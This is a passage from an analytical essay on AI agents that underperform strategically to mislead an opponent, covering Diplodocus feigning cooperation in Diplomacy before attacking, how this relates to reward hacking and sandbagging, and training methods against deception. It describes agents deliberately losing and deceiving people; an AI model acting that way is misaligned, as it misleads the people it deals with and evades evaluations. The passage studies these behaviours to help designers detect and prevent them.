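One view is that deliberate losing is ordinary strategy. Good players give up small things for larger ones and hide their intentions, and an agent's designer usually wants it to do the same. Dharna and colleagues also count Diplodocus as a success. It plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. Playing Italy, it moved into Austrian territory, then repeatedly supported Austria's units in ways that had no tactical purpose. The expert playing Austria, Markus Zijlstra, took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. On this view, the target should protect himself, and neither the reward nor the agent needs fixing.

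But Zijlstra knew that he was playing Diplomacy, where players expect betrayal. A customer bargaining with a company's agent has not agreed to play such a game, and may have no way to defend against it. It is reasonable to call the behaviour strategy when everybody knows that the game allows it, and in those cases D is also likely to be small.

Others might call every profitable hustle reward hacking. If the training environment is part of the specification, a gullible opponent is a flaw in it, like a simulator bug that lets a robot slide instead of walking. The label also draws attention to the specification, which the designer can change. She could penalize the agent for each thrown game, and against the trusting target, any penalty above 3.2 would make honest play more profitable. If she detected only one thrown game in five, though, the penalty would have to exceed 16.

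She could avoid having to detect thrown games by penalizing the agent whenever it loses game 1. With a penalty of P, throwing earns 5.0 − P and honest play earns 1.8 − 0.2P, so honest play earns more once P is above 4. At that level, an honest agent gives up an average of 0.8 units per match for losses it couldn't help. The penalty might also make the agent too cautious in games where a risky move is the right one.

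That label is so broad that it would cover beating any weak opponent. A chess program that wins because its opponent blunders also profits from a flaw in its environment, and no designer would want to penalize it for that. "Hacking" implies that the designer is getting something she didn't want, but if D is below 3.2, she prefers the hustle to honest play.

The argument for a separate category is that each existing label omits part of the behavior. Definitions of reward hacking don't mention anyone being misled, the narrow definition of sandbagging doesn't involve an opponent, and an agent can deceive without losing anything. If the whole combination had a name, evaluators would know to test whole matches, because tests that score each game separately would miss the pattern.

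However, a category defined by losing would also miss similar cases, such as the matching-pennies player who misled her target without losing a round. It makes more sense to treat strategic underperformance as one method of deception. "Strategic underperformance" describes what the agent does, while "reward hacking" describes a mismatch between its reward and what its designer wanted, so the same behavior can be both. A designer has to decide roughly what D is before she can tell whether the reward needs changing.

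If she decides that deception itself is the problem, she can train against it directly. Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first, path-specific objectives, trains the agent as though its actions had no effect on the target's decision. The weak army then gains nothing by defending and learns to retreat. A hustler trained this way would treat the offer of game 2 as already settled and try to win game 1.

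Path-specific objectives also stop the agent from influencing anyone for good reasons. In a second game, the agent knows a number that the target has to guess, so it can earn points only by sending a signal that the target uses. An agent trained with path-specific objectives learned nothing in this game. The other method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and switches to a better one only if a check finds no deception in it. The agent trained with shielding learned the best honest policy in both games.

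The check runs through every possible setting of the game and assumes the target's policy is fixed. Sahbane and colleagues used single-step games and note that checking every setting might become intractable in larger ones. But a hustle takes at least two games, and the target changes his behaviour between them.
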